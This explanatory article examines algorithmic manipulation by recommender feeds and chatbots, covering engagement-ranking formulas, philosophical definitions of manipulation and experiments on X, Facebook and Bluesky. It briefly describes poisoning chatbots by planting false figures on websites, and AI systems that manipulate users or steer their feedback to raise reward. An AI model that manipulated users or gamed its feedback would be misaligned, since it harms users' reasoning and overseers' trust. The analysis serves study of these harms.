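# Algorithmic manipulation of people and of data

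## How AI systems and their users shape each other

AI systems influence the people who use them through the posts they place first in a feed and the answers they write in a chat. Some of that influence is manipulation, meaning persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's ability to reason about a choice. People also influence AI systems, mostly without meaning to, because developers train the systems on what people write and click. A few do it on purpose, for instance by data poisoning, which means placing false or crafted data where a system will learn from it.

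A recommender system chooses and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Its most familiar product is a social media feed. A chatbot answers in ordinary language using a language model, a large network of numbers fitted to a huge quantity of text. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the relation between people and such systems as a feedback loop. Users' choices produce data that train the system, the system's suggestions influence what users choose next, and those choices go into the next round of training. The paper points out that librarians and television advertisements made recommendations before online platforms did, but a platform records its suggestions and users' responses, and it can retrain its models with little or no human oversight.

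Suppose that a town council proposes to raise property tax bills by 4% to repair a bridge. Dana, a resident, sees a post near the top of her feed claiming that the tax will double, and she replies with the right figure. The platform stores her reply and the half minute she spent on the post. The next time its model is trained on such records, it predicts slightly more replies from people like Dana to posts of this sort, so the platform shows the post, or ones like it, to more of her neighbours. Some of them reply too, and the post's author notices the attention and writes a sequel. All of this becomes new data, but unless the platform also analyses the text of replies, the data doesn't distinguish Dana's correction from a reply praising the post.

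Researchers outside the companies rarely observe the whole feedback loop. Pedreschi and colleagues note that the available data typically show what users chose but not what the system had recommended, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their recommenders. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) point out that a missing click may mean only that the person never saw the item, and what people see depends largely on the recommender. However, the loop can correct mistakes as well as entrench them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an intervention forced a recommender to take in new data, which allowed it to correct its inaccurate estimate of users' preferences.

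### How a feed predicts engagement

Most large feeds are built around engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that on a platform funded by advertising, more time spent brings more revenue and more data for targeting advertisements. It describes four stages in a typical recommender. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts what may be billions of remaining items down to a manageable set, ranking gives each candidate a score, and re-ranking adjusts the order, for example so that one source does not fill the screen.

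X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow the arithmetic. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version and found that the system gathers some 1,700 posts when a user opens the main feed. A model then predicts 15 probabilities for each post: that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The base score is a weighted sum,

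S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight that the platform attaches to that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, stress that these are different sorts of quantity. The probabilities are forecasts, while the weights express the platform's judgment of what a like or a reply is worth. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In the weights it published in August 2026, the reply had fallen to 5.0.

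A small invented calculation gives an idea of how much hangs on that number. Say the model predicts the following responses per thousand people like Dana, and leave the weights for reposts and likes at their 2023 values:

| Post | Replies | Reposts | Likes | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tax will double" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 29 | 12 |
| The council's explanation | 1 | 2 | 16 | 23.5 | 15 |

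The posts and the readers are the same in both cases, and the order flips. (The real sum has more terms, and X adjusts the result afterwards, for instance by marking down posts from accounts the user does not follow.)

Researchers interpret replies differently. Li and Gao class a reply as thoughtful engagement, since it takes reading and writing. Moehring and colleagues call comments ambiguous because people comment on things they dislike as well as things they like, and Dana's correction somewhat supports this view. Platforms do try to capture dislike. X's documentation for its May 2026 code lists predicted blocks, mutes and reports among the terms of the sum, with negative weights. However, Bekavac and Mayer could not establish which behaviour the 2025 release rewarded, because all 30 weights in the code default to zero and X sets the working values elsewhere.

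Recommendation systems predict individual users' behaviour less well than their reputation suggests. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The chance is this low even though he estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years generates data on more than half a million videos. He argues that the systems do better in the aggregate, at finding posts that will spread widely and at matching niche material to the minority who will respond to it.

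### How a chatbot is built and how it answers

Developers first train a language model through pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text and its internal numbers, called parameters, are adjusted to reduce the errors. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The model's guesses are close to random at first and improve with practice. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the training text contains an immense number of examples from across the internet. OpenAI's training text includes public forum posts and blogs, filtered to remove spam and other unwanted material. Anything Dana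 writes about the bridge in an open forum may therefore become training data for a future model.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text but is not yet a helpful assistant. Developers next fine-tune it on smaller datasets chosen for a purpose, such as examples of good answers. They then train it on human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer. Users can supply some of this material themselves. OpenAI trains on conversations from its consumer services unless the user opts out, and by default excludes those of business customers, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Rating an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down can make the entire conversation available for training even after an opt-out, according to OpenAI's help pages. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, similarly stores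 the whole conversation behind such a rating for up to five years and may train on the feedback, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*

Training does not help a model answer questions about a tax proposed last week, so developers connect the model to the web for recent matters. The chatbot then performs retrieval, which means fetching documents while it composes an answer. When Dana asks how much more she will pay, the chatbot searches the web, fetches a handful of pages and places their text next to her question in the model's input. The model writes its answer from that combined input, and its parameters do not change. A false page can thus affect an answer on the day it appears, but only if the chatbot fetches it. A falsehood in training data cannot affect answers until the next model is released, but it may then do so even when the chatbot fetches nothing.

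### Where influence enters

AI systems influence people through their output, in Dana's case the order of her feed and the wording of the chatbot's reply. The two used to be separate, but Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use people's conversations with its AI features to select posts and advertisements on its platforms, so a chat about hiking might bring up hiking groups or an advertisement for boots. The company excludes conversations about political views when choosing advertisements, but did not announce the same exclusion for posts. On X, the chatbot Grok answers inside the feed, so Dana could ask it about the doubling claim directly beneath the claim. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X, found that people mostly call on it to obtain, clarify or check information, usually in response to a post already in the conversation. It also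 found that most users try Grok only once and that its replies reach few readers.

People can also influence AI systems through the data those systems take in. A recommender responds to behaviour, so anyone who can produce clicks and replies can affect it. People can influence a language model through its training text, feedback and the pages it retrieves.

The text used to train AI models increasingly includes the output of earlier models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled more than five million web pages and estimated that about 24% of the pages open to automated collection in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They corrected for the errors of AI-detection software, which also flags human writing. The estimated share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. If a local business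 asks a chatbot for a paragraph on a bridge tax and publishes it online with a wrong figure, a later model may well train on that paragraph.

User feedback can bias a model even when nobody feeds it false information. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) took pairs of identical models and trained one copy on simulated feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on the reverse. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties disagree strongly. The copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of the questions, depending on the model family, and in every run the average difference matched the political lean of the feedback. Some of the divergence may be noise from the training process, but noise alone would not lean so consistently. The 90/10 split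 was a stress test, and real customers would probably be much less divided by party. In a smaller trial, completely mixing the two audiences' feedback reduced disagreement between the copies from 31.9% to 3.8%, which suggests that developers have considerable control over this effect.

### Attacks, side effects and honest errors

Suppose one of Dana's neighbours wrongly comes to believe the tax will double. An opponent of the bridge may have put the figure on a dozen websites for chatbots to find, or hired accounts to reply to the post so that the feed would promote it. That would be a deliberate attack. Or the post's author may have misread the proposal, and the ranking formula showed the post to thousands of people because it drew replies. The harm would then be a side effect of the objective its designers chose for the system, which was engagement. Or the chatbot may have had the correct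 page but misstated the number, an error that serves nobody's purpose. Bengio and colleagues observe that current systems still provide false information at times.

Narayanan reconstructed a real case of a side effect at Facebook from company statements and leaked documents. In 2018 the company introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions", meant to favour friends and family over brands and media. Resharing a post counted 30 times as much as liking it. A year later the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight, and Narayanan thinks it quite possible that this second attempt backfired too, since divisive posts reliably attract comments. One former social media producer admitted to posting divisive material for that reason. This falls somewhere between the categories,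 because the producer supplied real posts to real readers but chose them to exploit the formula.

A recommender's predictions can also damage its data as a side effect. Adomavicius and colleagues call it "preference pollution" when a displayed prediction alters the rating a person later gives. In the experiments they review, users who saw an artificially raised prediction rated the item higher after trying it, and a lowered prediction had the opposite effect. The recommender then trains on those ratings as if they were independent opinions. The result resembles tampering, even though no one has tampered with the data.

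The categories need different remedies. Filters and account checks target attackers, changing the weights addresses a bad objective, and better sources or better models reduce honest errors. But once a company discovers that its objective spreads falsehoods, leaving it in place is a decision, and the results are harder to call unintended.

### How researchers measure influence

Comparing heavy users with light users won't show whether the feed changed opinion in Dana's town, because people who already resent taxes may seek out angry posts. Experiments avoid this problem through random assignment. Researchers randomly choose which version of the feed each person receives, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The group that doesn't receive the treatment being studied is called the control group.

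Suppose 10,000 residents take part. Half see the engagement-ranked feed for a month, and the other half, the control group, see posts in chronological order. At the end, 46% of the first group oppose the tax, compared with 42% of the control group. The effect is 4 percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. It would also be accurate, but more alarming, to say that opposition was almost 10% higher, because 4 is nearly a tenth of 42. Visokay and colleagues use percentage points to measure growth over time, reporting that the share of pages with AI text rose by 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

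Chance differences between the groups leave some uncertainty. With 5,000 people in each, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from about 2 to 6 points. With 500 in each, it would run from about −2 to 10, so the experiment could not rule out that the feed had no effect.

Many studies measure attitudes on a scale instead of counting opponents, and report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and is calculated as the square root of the average squared distance from it. If half the residents rate the tax at 30 out of 100 and half at 70, the average is 50, everybody is 20 points away from it, and so the standard deviation is 20. A feed that lowers average support from 50 to 47 then has an effect of 3/20, or 0.15 standard deviations. This unit lets readers compare studies that used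 different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would move a person from the middle of the town to about 44th place out of 100, counting from the lowest support.

Pedreschi and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind usually need the platform's cooperation. A month with a fixed algorithm also captures at most the early turns of the loop. Observational studies can cover longer periods, but they support weaker conclusions about cause. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), for example, examined real messages to chatbots and found lasting drops in the diversity of concepts after the release of new GPT versions. The paper presents this as the first real-world evidence of a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them and learn them again. However, the study had no control group that kept the old models, so some of the drop could be due to changes in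 who was using the chatbot or what they used it for.

Simulation is the remaining option when neither method is practical. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation in which a program sends police officers each day to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers find more crime where they patrol, their reports go back into the program, and the simulated crime figures drift from the historical record. The drift was corrected by making the program less likely to send officers back to a district as the crimes they found there were added to the data.

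## What makes influence on a person manipulative

An experiment can show that a feed moved opinion on the bridge tax by 4 points without showing that it did so unfairly. A feed that showed more residents the council's accounts might have moved opinion just as much. Persuasion in the broad sense is any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. Philosophers often use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define as offering people reasons that they can think about and evaluate.

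Suppose a campaigner wants Dana to sign a petition against the tax. He could show her the accounts and argue that a cheaper repair would do, which is rational persuasion. If her landlord threatened to evict her unless she signed, that would be coercion, because the threat would leave signing as her only sensible option without impairing her reasoning. A nudge changes the setting of a choice without changing the options or their drawbacks, such as by ticking the "sign" box in advance on a web form. Deception means intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false, as when the campaigner tells Dana that the tax will double and knows that it won't. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and so do Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*.

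It is harder to say what else counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that could reasonably be called manipulative, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and threats to end a friendship. Some of these work by trickery and others by pressure, and philosophers disagree about what they have in common.

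### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if its targets are unaware of it and could not easily discover it. This distinguishes manipulation from arguments and threats, which people usually notice, and it fits the feeling of having been played when people find out later. Digital platforms are a particular worry under this definition because they hold detailed records of their users and can adjust what each one sees from moment to moment. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described an alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

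Much manipulation, however, is done openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* gives examples. In one, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt, though he does not conceal the tactic. In another, a marketing expert approaching 30 sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but she still begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

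Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Under it, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated her if she sees through the appeal, and policymakers may conclude that they should educate buyers when they ought to restrain salesmen. Susser and colleagues have a partial answer, because they treat attempted covertness as central and say that a manipulator whose target catches on has merely failed. This answer covers the salesman but not the father, who never tried to hide anything.

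Hiddenness is still central in research on chatbots. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) contrasts open advocacy with the covert pursuit of an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. In the covert case, the objective is hidden, but the technique may be entirely visible. A chatbot could argue openly for one building contractor without Dana knowing that the contractor paid for the recommendation.

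### Faulty states of mind

The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at the state of mind that a manipulator tries to produce. In his 1996 account, which he summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice. On this account, the father's guilt trip is manipulative even if he conceals nothing, provided he is trying to cause more guilt than a holiday in New York warrants.

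In Noggle's 1996 version, the influencer's own standards determine whether a mental state is faulty. If the person who wrote the post in Dana's feed sincerely believes that the tax will ruin the town and sets out to frighten his readers, he considers their fear appropriate. On this version he is therefore not manipulating them, even if the fear is baseless. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which counts him as a manipulator but may also count honest people who are simply wrong. The influencer's standard is also hard to apply to software, which may not regard anything as faulty.

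Pressure is a further difficulty, because a teenager who nags for a phone until a parent gives in need not have caused any false belief or unfitting emotion. In his later "Mistake Account" (2025), Noggle answers that pressure, like trickery, works by inducing a mistake, because it gets people to act against their own better judgment. That may be true of some parents, but others will have sensibly decided that peace at home is worth buying a phone.

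Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals that person's reasons for doing so. His definition leaves out both concealment and fault. It fits engagement ranking rather well, since a formula that adds up predicted replies and likes contains no term for whether a post gives anyone a good reason to reply. But the definition is very broad and can include parents coaxing small children. Klenk accepts this because he thinks manipulation is often permissible.

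Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover all the cases. According to the Stanford entry, Anne Barnhill suggests it is often more useful to identify which feature of an influence prompted a complaint of manipulation and ask whether that feature is objectionable.

### Four features to look for in an AI system

Carroll and colleagues examine four features that definitions of manipulation draw on. They find problems both with requiring any one of these features and with leaving it out.

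| Feature | The question | If a definition requires it | If a definition omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Would changing people raise the system's reward in training? | Manipulation that arises by chance escapes | Developers may overlook a cause that they can change |
| Intent | Does the system act as if it were planning for the effect? | Nobody agrees on how to measure it | One-off accidents count |
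| Covertness | How unaware are people of what the system is trying to change? | It is unclear which kinds of ignorance matter | Open persuasion may count |
| Harm | Does the influence leave people worse off? | Somebody must decide which changes are bad | Welcome influence, such as teaching, counts |

A diagram can define an incentive exactly. Arrows run from the system's action to whatever it affects, and from there to the reward. The system has an incentive to control a reader's mood if some path from action to reward runs through the mood. On Dana's feed, one such path would go from an alarming post to her anger, then to a reply, and then to a higher reward. Even if such a path exists, the system may not follow it, because it may have had too little data or training to find it.

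Evidence of intent would help establish whether a system's influence is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" without implying that the system has a mind. Under one definition they discuss, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a system intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its objective better. Checking this requires knowing what the system expects, which is seldom easy to determine for a language model. A more practical test is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts its behaviour to keep its influence.

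Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably the indispensable feature of the four. They argue that when people know about an influence, it is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they do not. Klenk's marketing expert is a counterexample. She knew about the advertisements and had not agreed to them, yet nobody had taken away any of her options.

Judging whether something harms a person requires choosing what to compare it with. On one definition, an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. But without her engagement-ranked feed, Dana might have a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's, or no social media at all. Whether her feed looks harmful could depend on which of these it is compared with.

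### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Many definitions build in intent. Noggle's does, as Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes: a manipulator intentionally influences someone's attitudes. This gives rise to an argument that much of what people call algorithmic manipulation is nothing of the kind:

1. Manipulating people requires an intention to influence them.
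2. Feeds and chatbots have no intentions.
3. Therefore feeds and chatbots do not manipulate anyone.
4. Developers often neither intend nor foresee the influence that their systems come to have.
5. Therefore, in those cases, nobody manipulates anyone.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) tests this reasoning on an imaginary engineer at Instagram. She trains an algorithm to find videos and advertisements that interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing users of all political views far-right videos that urge insurrection, next to advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and horrified viewers keep watching. The engineer had no idea that this would happen, but a horrified viewer who goes on to buy a gun may still seem to have been manipulated.

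Anyone who rejects the first premise still needs a way to distinguish manipulation from other things that bypass a person's reasoning. The Cardiff piece requires that the behaviour's tendency to bypass reasoning be part of the explanation for why the behaviour exists. Suppose Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, with whom he used to drink, and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's reasoning but hasn't manipulated him, since the effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks that way. The algorithm, however, shows those videos because of their effect on viewers, since training favoured whatever kept people watching.

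An incentive can thus substitute for intent, provided that training has acted on it. This condition also excludes accidents. A feed that shows Dana a frightening post once, at random, is not manipulating her, but a feed that keeps showing her such posts because fear brought replies may well be. The condition could still be too broad. It seems to cover a newborn's cry, which presumably evolved because it moves adults before they have time to deliberate, yet few people would accuse a newborn of manipulation. The condition is also hard to verify from outside, because that requires knowing why a system behaves as it does. In 2025, for instance, X's published code left out the working weights.

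Another reply keeps the requirement of intent but weakens it. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting others to do what one wants while being reckless about the means. On this view, the company can again count as a manipulator if it trains a system to obtain replies and never checks how the system obtains them. Other philosophers prefer to call a system's influence "manipulation-like" and reserve "manipulation" for people. The choice of word does not make the problem smaller. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that unintended manipulation may be a greater threat than deliberate manipulation by people using AI. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems whether or not the manipulation is intended.

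### Process harm and outcome harm

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind distinguish two ways in which manipulation can hurt someone. Process harm lies in the attempt to get round a person's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their disadvantage.

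Either kind of harm can occur alone. Suppose a chatbot exaggerates the danger of the old bridge to scare Dana onto another route, which turns out to be quicker. She has suffered process harm but is better off. Or suppose the council's engineers give her an honest and complete case for the repair, she votes for it, and the contractor goes bankrupt halfway through. She is worse off, but nobody interfered with her reasoning.

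Counting manipulative tactics does not measure their effect on people. Akbulut and colleagues measured both and found that how often the tactics were used did not consistently predict how much people changed their minds or behaviour. Lawmakers also have to choose whether to base restrictions on tactics or on results. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation only when it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

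A lie can manipulate someone without bypassing their reasoning. Susser and colleagues describe someone who gets a partner to clean the house by lying that his mother is about to visit. The partner reasons faultlessly, but from a false premise. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) are therefore slightly off when they say, in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, that deception always carries high process harm because it always circumvents rational decision-making. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, go further and argue that people can be fully autonomous while someone manipulates them, so any loss of autonomy needs empirical proof. The usual answer is that people with false beliefs are less able to reach their own goals, even if every choice remains theirs.

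The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most people would probably approve, but they would also think it better if the friend had found an honest way to do it. This preference is hard to explain unless the manipulation was to some degree bad in itself, though evidently a good enough outcome can outweigh that.

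### Hard cases

Manipulation does not require falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop a friend from flying by listing recent plane crashes, all of them real. On Noggle's account, this is manipulation if the friend ends up more afraid than the danger warrants. On the hidden-influence account, it depends on whether the friend can easily tell that the speaker has selected the facts. Dana, for example, expects a campaign leaflet to be one-sided and discounts it accordingly, but she does not expect this of a summary she requests from a chatbot. The same true facts could therefore be fair in the leaflet and manipulative in the chat. One-sidedness alone seems too common to condemn. In the DeepMind experiments, even the control group, which never spoke to the model, read information cards that favoured one option.

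A charity might print a photograph of a hungry child with the caption "We chose this picture because it raises the most money." Susser and colleagues would have to say this is not manipulative, because nothing is hidden. Noggle would ask whether the pity fits the facts, which seems a better test. By that test, graphic pictures of diseased lungs are not manipulative even if they tell smokers nothing new, because the fear is proportionate to the risk. A campaign that stirred up terror of a harmless food would be manipulative even if it disclosed its methods.

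A standard example of a hidden push towards a healthy choice is a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level and cake below. Susser and colleagues find this plausibly manipulative because it exploits a bias outside the diner's awareness, but they say the benefit may justify it. They don't have this concern about nutrition labels, which help people reflect. On Noggle's account, there is less to object to in the cafeteria, since a diner who takes an apple because it was in front of her has hardly acquired a faulty state of mind.

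Defenders of nudges reply that something has to be at eye level, and a platform could likewise say that some post has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, a platform cannot avoid affecting its users, but it still has to justify choosing an order to produce a particular effect.

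The hardest case to classify is a slow change of taste that the person later welcomes. Say Dana's feed shows her more and more videos about birds, because people who like birds scroll for longer. A year later she has taken up birdwatching and is glad of it. She never noticed the influence, so it was hidden, but there is nothing faulty about liking birds, and she is no worse off.

### Would people endorse the change?

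One proposal for such cases is to ask the people concerned. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses two further kinds of preference to distinguish permissible changes of preference from manipulation. Meta-preferences are about what one wants to want, as when people wish they didn't have a prejudice. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences change. Someone might welcome a taste acquired through learning but reject the same taste if it came from an induced addiction. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) concludes that an ideal recommender would respect its users' views on how their preferences are changed. By this standard, Dana's birdwatching is fine if she is happy to be a birdwatcher and accepts how the feed made her one.

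Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users directly. Facebook could ask users how much time they want to spend on the site next month and take the answer into account, or ask them after a change whether they approve of it. This would tie the judgment to what users say they want. However, companies have a financial interest in ignoring some answers, and honouring others might be wrong, for instance if a user wanted help in becoming more hateful.

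A deeper objection is that the endorsement may itself be a product of the influence. Whatever made Dana love birds also made her approve of loving them. A feed that drew her into a conspiracy theory might win her approval in the same way, since converts are often grateful. Training a system on approval would make this worse by rewarding it for producing approval. Carroll and colleagues describe the general problem of a system influencing users to give feedback that raises its reward without benefiting them.

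Asking beforehand avoids that circle, but outside influences shaped the earlier preferences too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want in matters such as work, care and risk. It also notes that schools and public health campaigns deliberately change preferences, and that many institutions regard this as legitimate. If only changes that people had asked for were permissible, much of education would be impermissible. Asking what Dana would endorse with full information, ample time and no pressure doesn't help either. Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing those conditions already expresses a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

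A person's objection to an influence is therefore stronger evidence than her approval. If Dana learns how her feed changed her and objects, her objection counts heavily against the feed, because the same influence could easily have led her to approve. Her approval would count for more if she had agreed to the method in advance, and if residents whose feeds had not changed heard what happened to her and said they would welcome it too.

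## What feed ranking does to attention, behaviour and political views

Dana can endorse or object to her feed's effects on her only if it has had some. Several large experiments have tried to measure the effects of feeds. Most of them study feeds that score each post by a weighted sum of predicted actions, as described earlier.

Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that Dana likes a photograph of the bridge at sunset and a 1% chance that she replies to it. For an angry post about the tax, it predicts a 5% chance of each. If likes and replies carry equal weight, the photograph ranks first, with a score of 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 against 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 for the angry post. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the photograph scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 and the angry post scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.55. The angry post now ranks first, even though Dana is still twice as likely to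 like the photograph.

Position alone affects which posts people choose to read. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, each with ten posts, and asked them to choose up to three they would like to read more about. Different participants saw the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%, although participants rarely named position as a reason for their choice. Position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found a post.

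### What engagement ranking promotes

Giving replies a heavy weight can promote posts people dislike, if they often reply to such posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found this pattern on X. According to Bonk (2026), in *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*, the 715 US participants completed an inventory of their values and installed a browser extension that collected posts from X's algorithmic "For You" and chronological "Following" feeds. The algorithm tended to promote posts that clashed with participants' stated values.

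Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. But the researchers write in Stuff that the algorithm learned more from these replies than from the many likes. So someone who corrects posts she objects to, as Dana did, would receive more of them. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. An earlier audit that Li and Gao review also found that X amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want.

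An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network than X, tested the effect of ranking by engagement, which audits of X cannot separate from everything else the company does to its feed. The researchers could isolate it because they wrote the ranking formulas themselves. According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, they randomly assigned 2,000 US partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by engagement, the second was chronological, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reports that engagement ranking amplified toxic, moralised and emotional political content, and that the third feed reduced this without spoiling people's experience of the platform.

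A few enthusiastic users can also affect what everyone else sees. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models a news ranking in which a click raises an article's popularity by 1, and a click followed by a "highlight", the model's version of a like or share, raises it by 1 + η. At the highest simulated setting, η = 100, one person who highlights an article adds as much popularity as 101 people who only click on it. People with extreme views highlight more often, so the articles they prefer rise in the ranking. If the ranking is also personalised by political side, those articles rise in the lists of moderates on the same side, who then click on them more.

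In one experiment, people clicked on more extreme content when the ranking combined strong personalisation with a large reward for highlights than when the ranking was neutral. The experiment changed both features at once, so their effects can be separated only in the simulations. It also measured clicks, which may not reflect what people came to believe.

### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

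The best-known test of whether feed ranking changes beliefs took place during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, switched a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months.

The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms and greatly changed what they saw. It showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also showed them less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. However, it did not significantly change affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the opposing one), polarization on issues,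 political knowledge or other key attitudes.

This is good evidence that three months of chronological ordering does not make Facebook and Instagram users much less polarized. It is weaker evidence that the algorithms had never affected them, because most participants had presumably been using algorithmic feeds for years.

### Switching the algorithm on and off on X

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this setting to run an experiment without the company's involvement. They paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

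Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so random assignment produced two experiments. Of those who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed. Of those who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched and 1,918 stayed. The effects below compare switchers with stayers, in percentage points.

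| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (95% confidence interval) | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
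| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

Switching feed ranking off had no statistically significant effects. A lack of participants does not explain this, since that experiment was three times as large as the switching-on experiment. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. That would move someone in the middle of the group from 50th to about 55th place out of 100. The intervals are wide, so the true effects could be quite small or nearly twice as large as the estimates.

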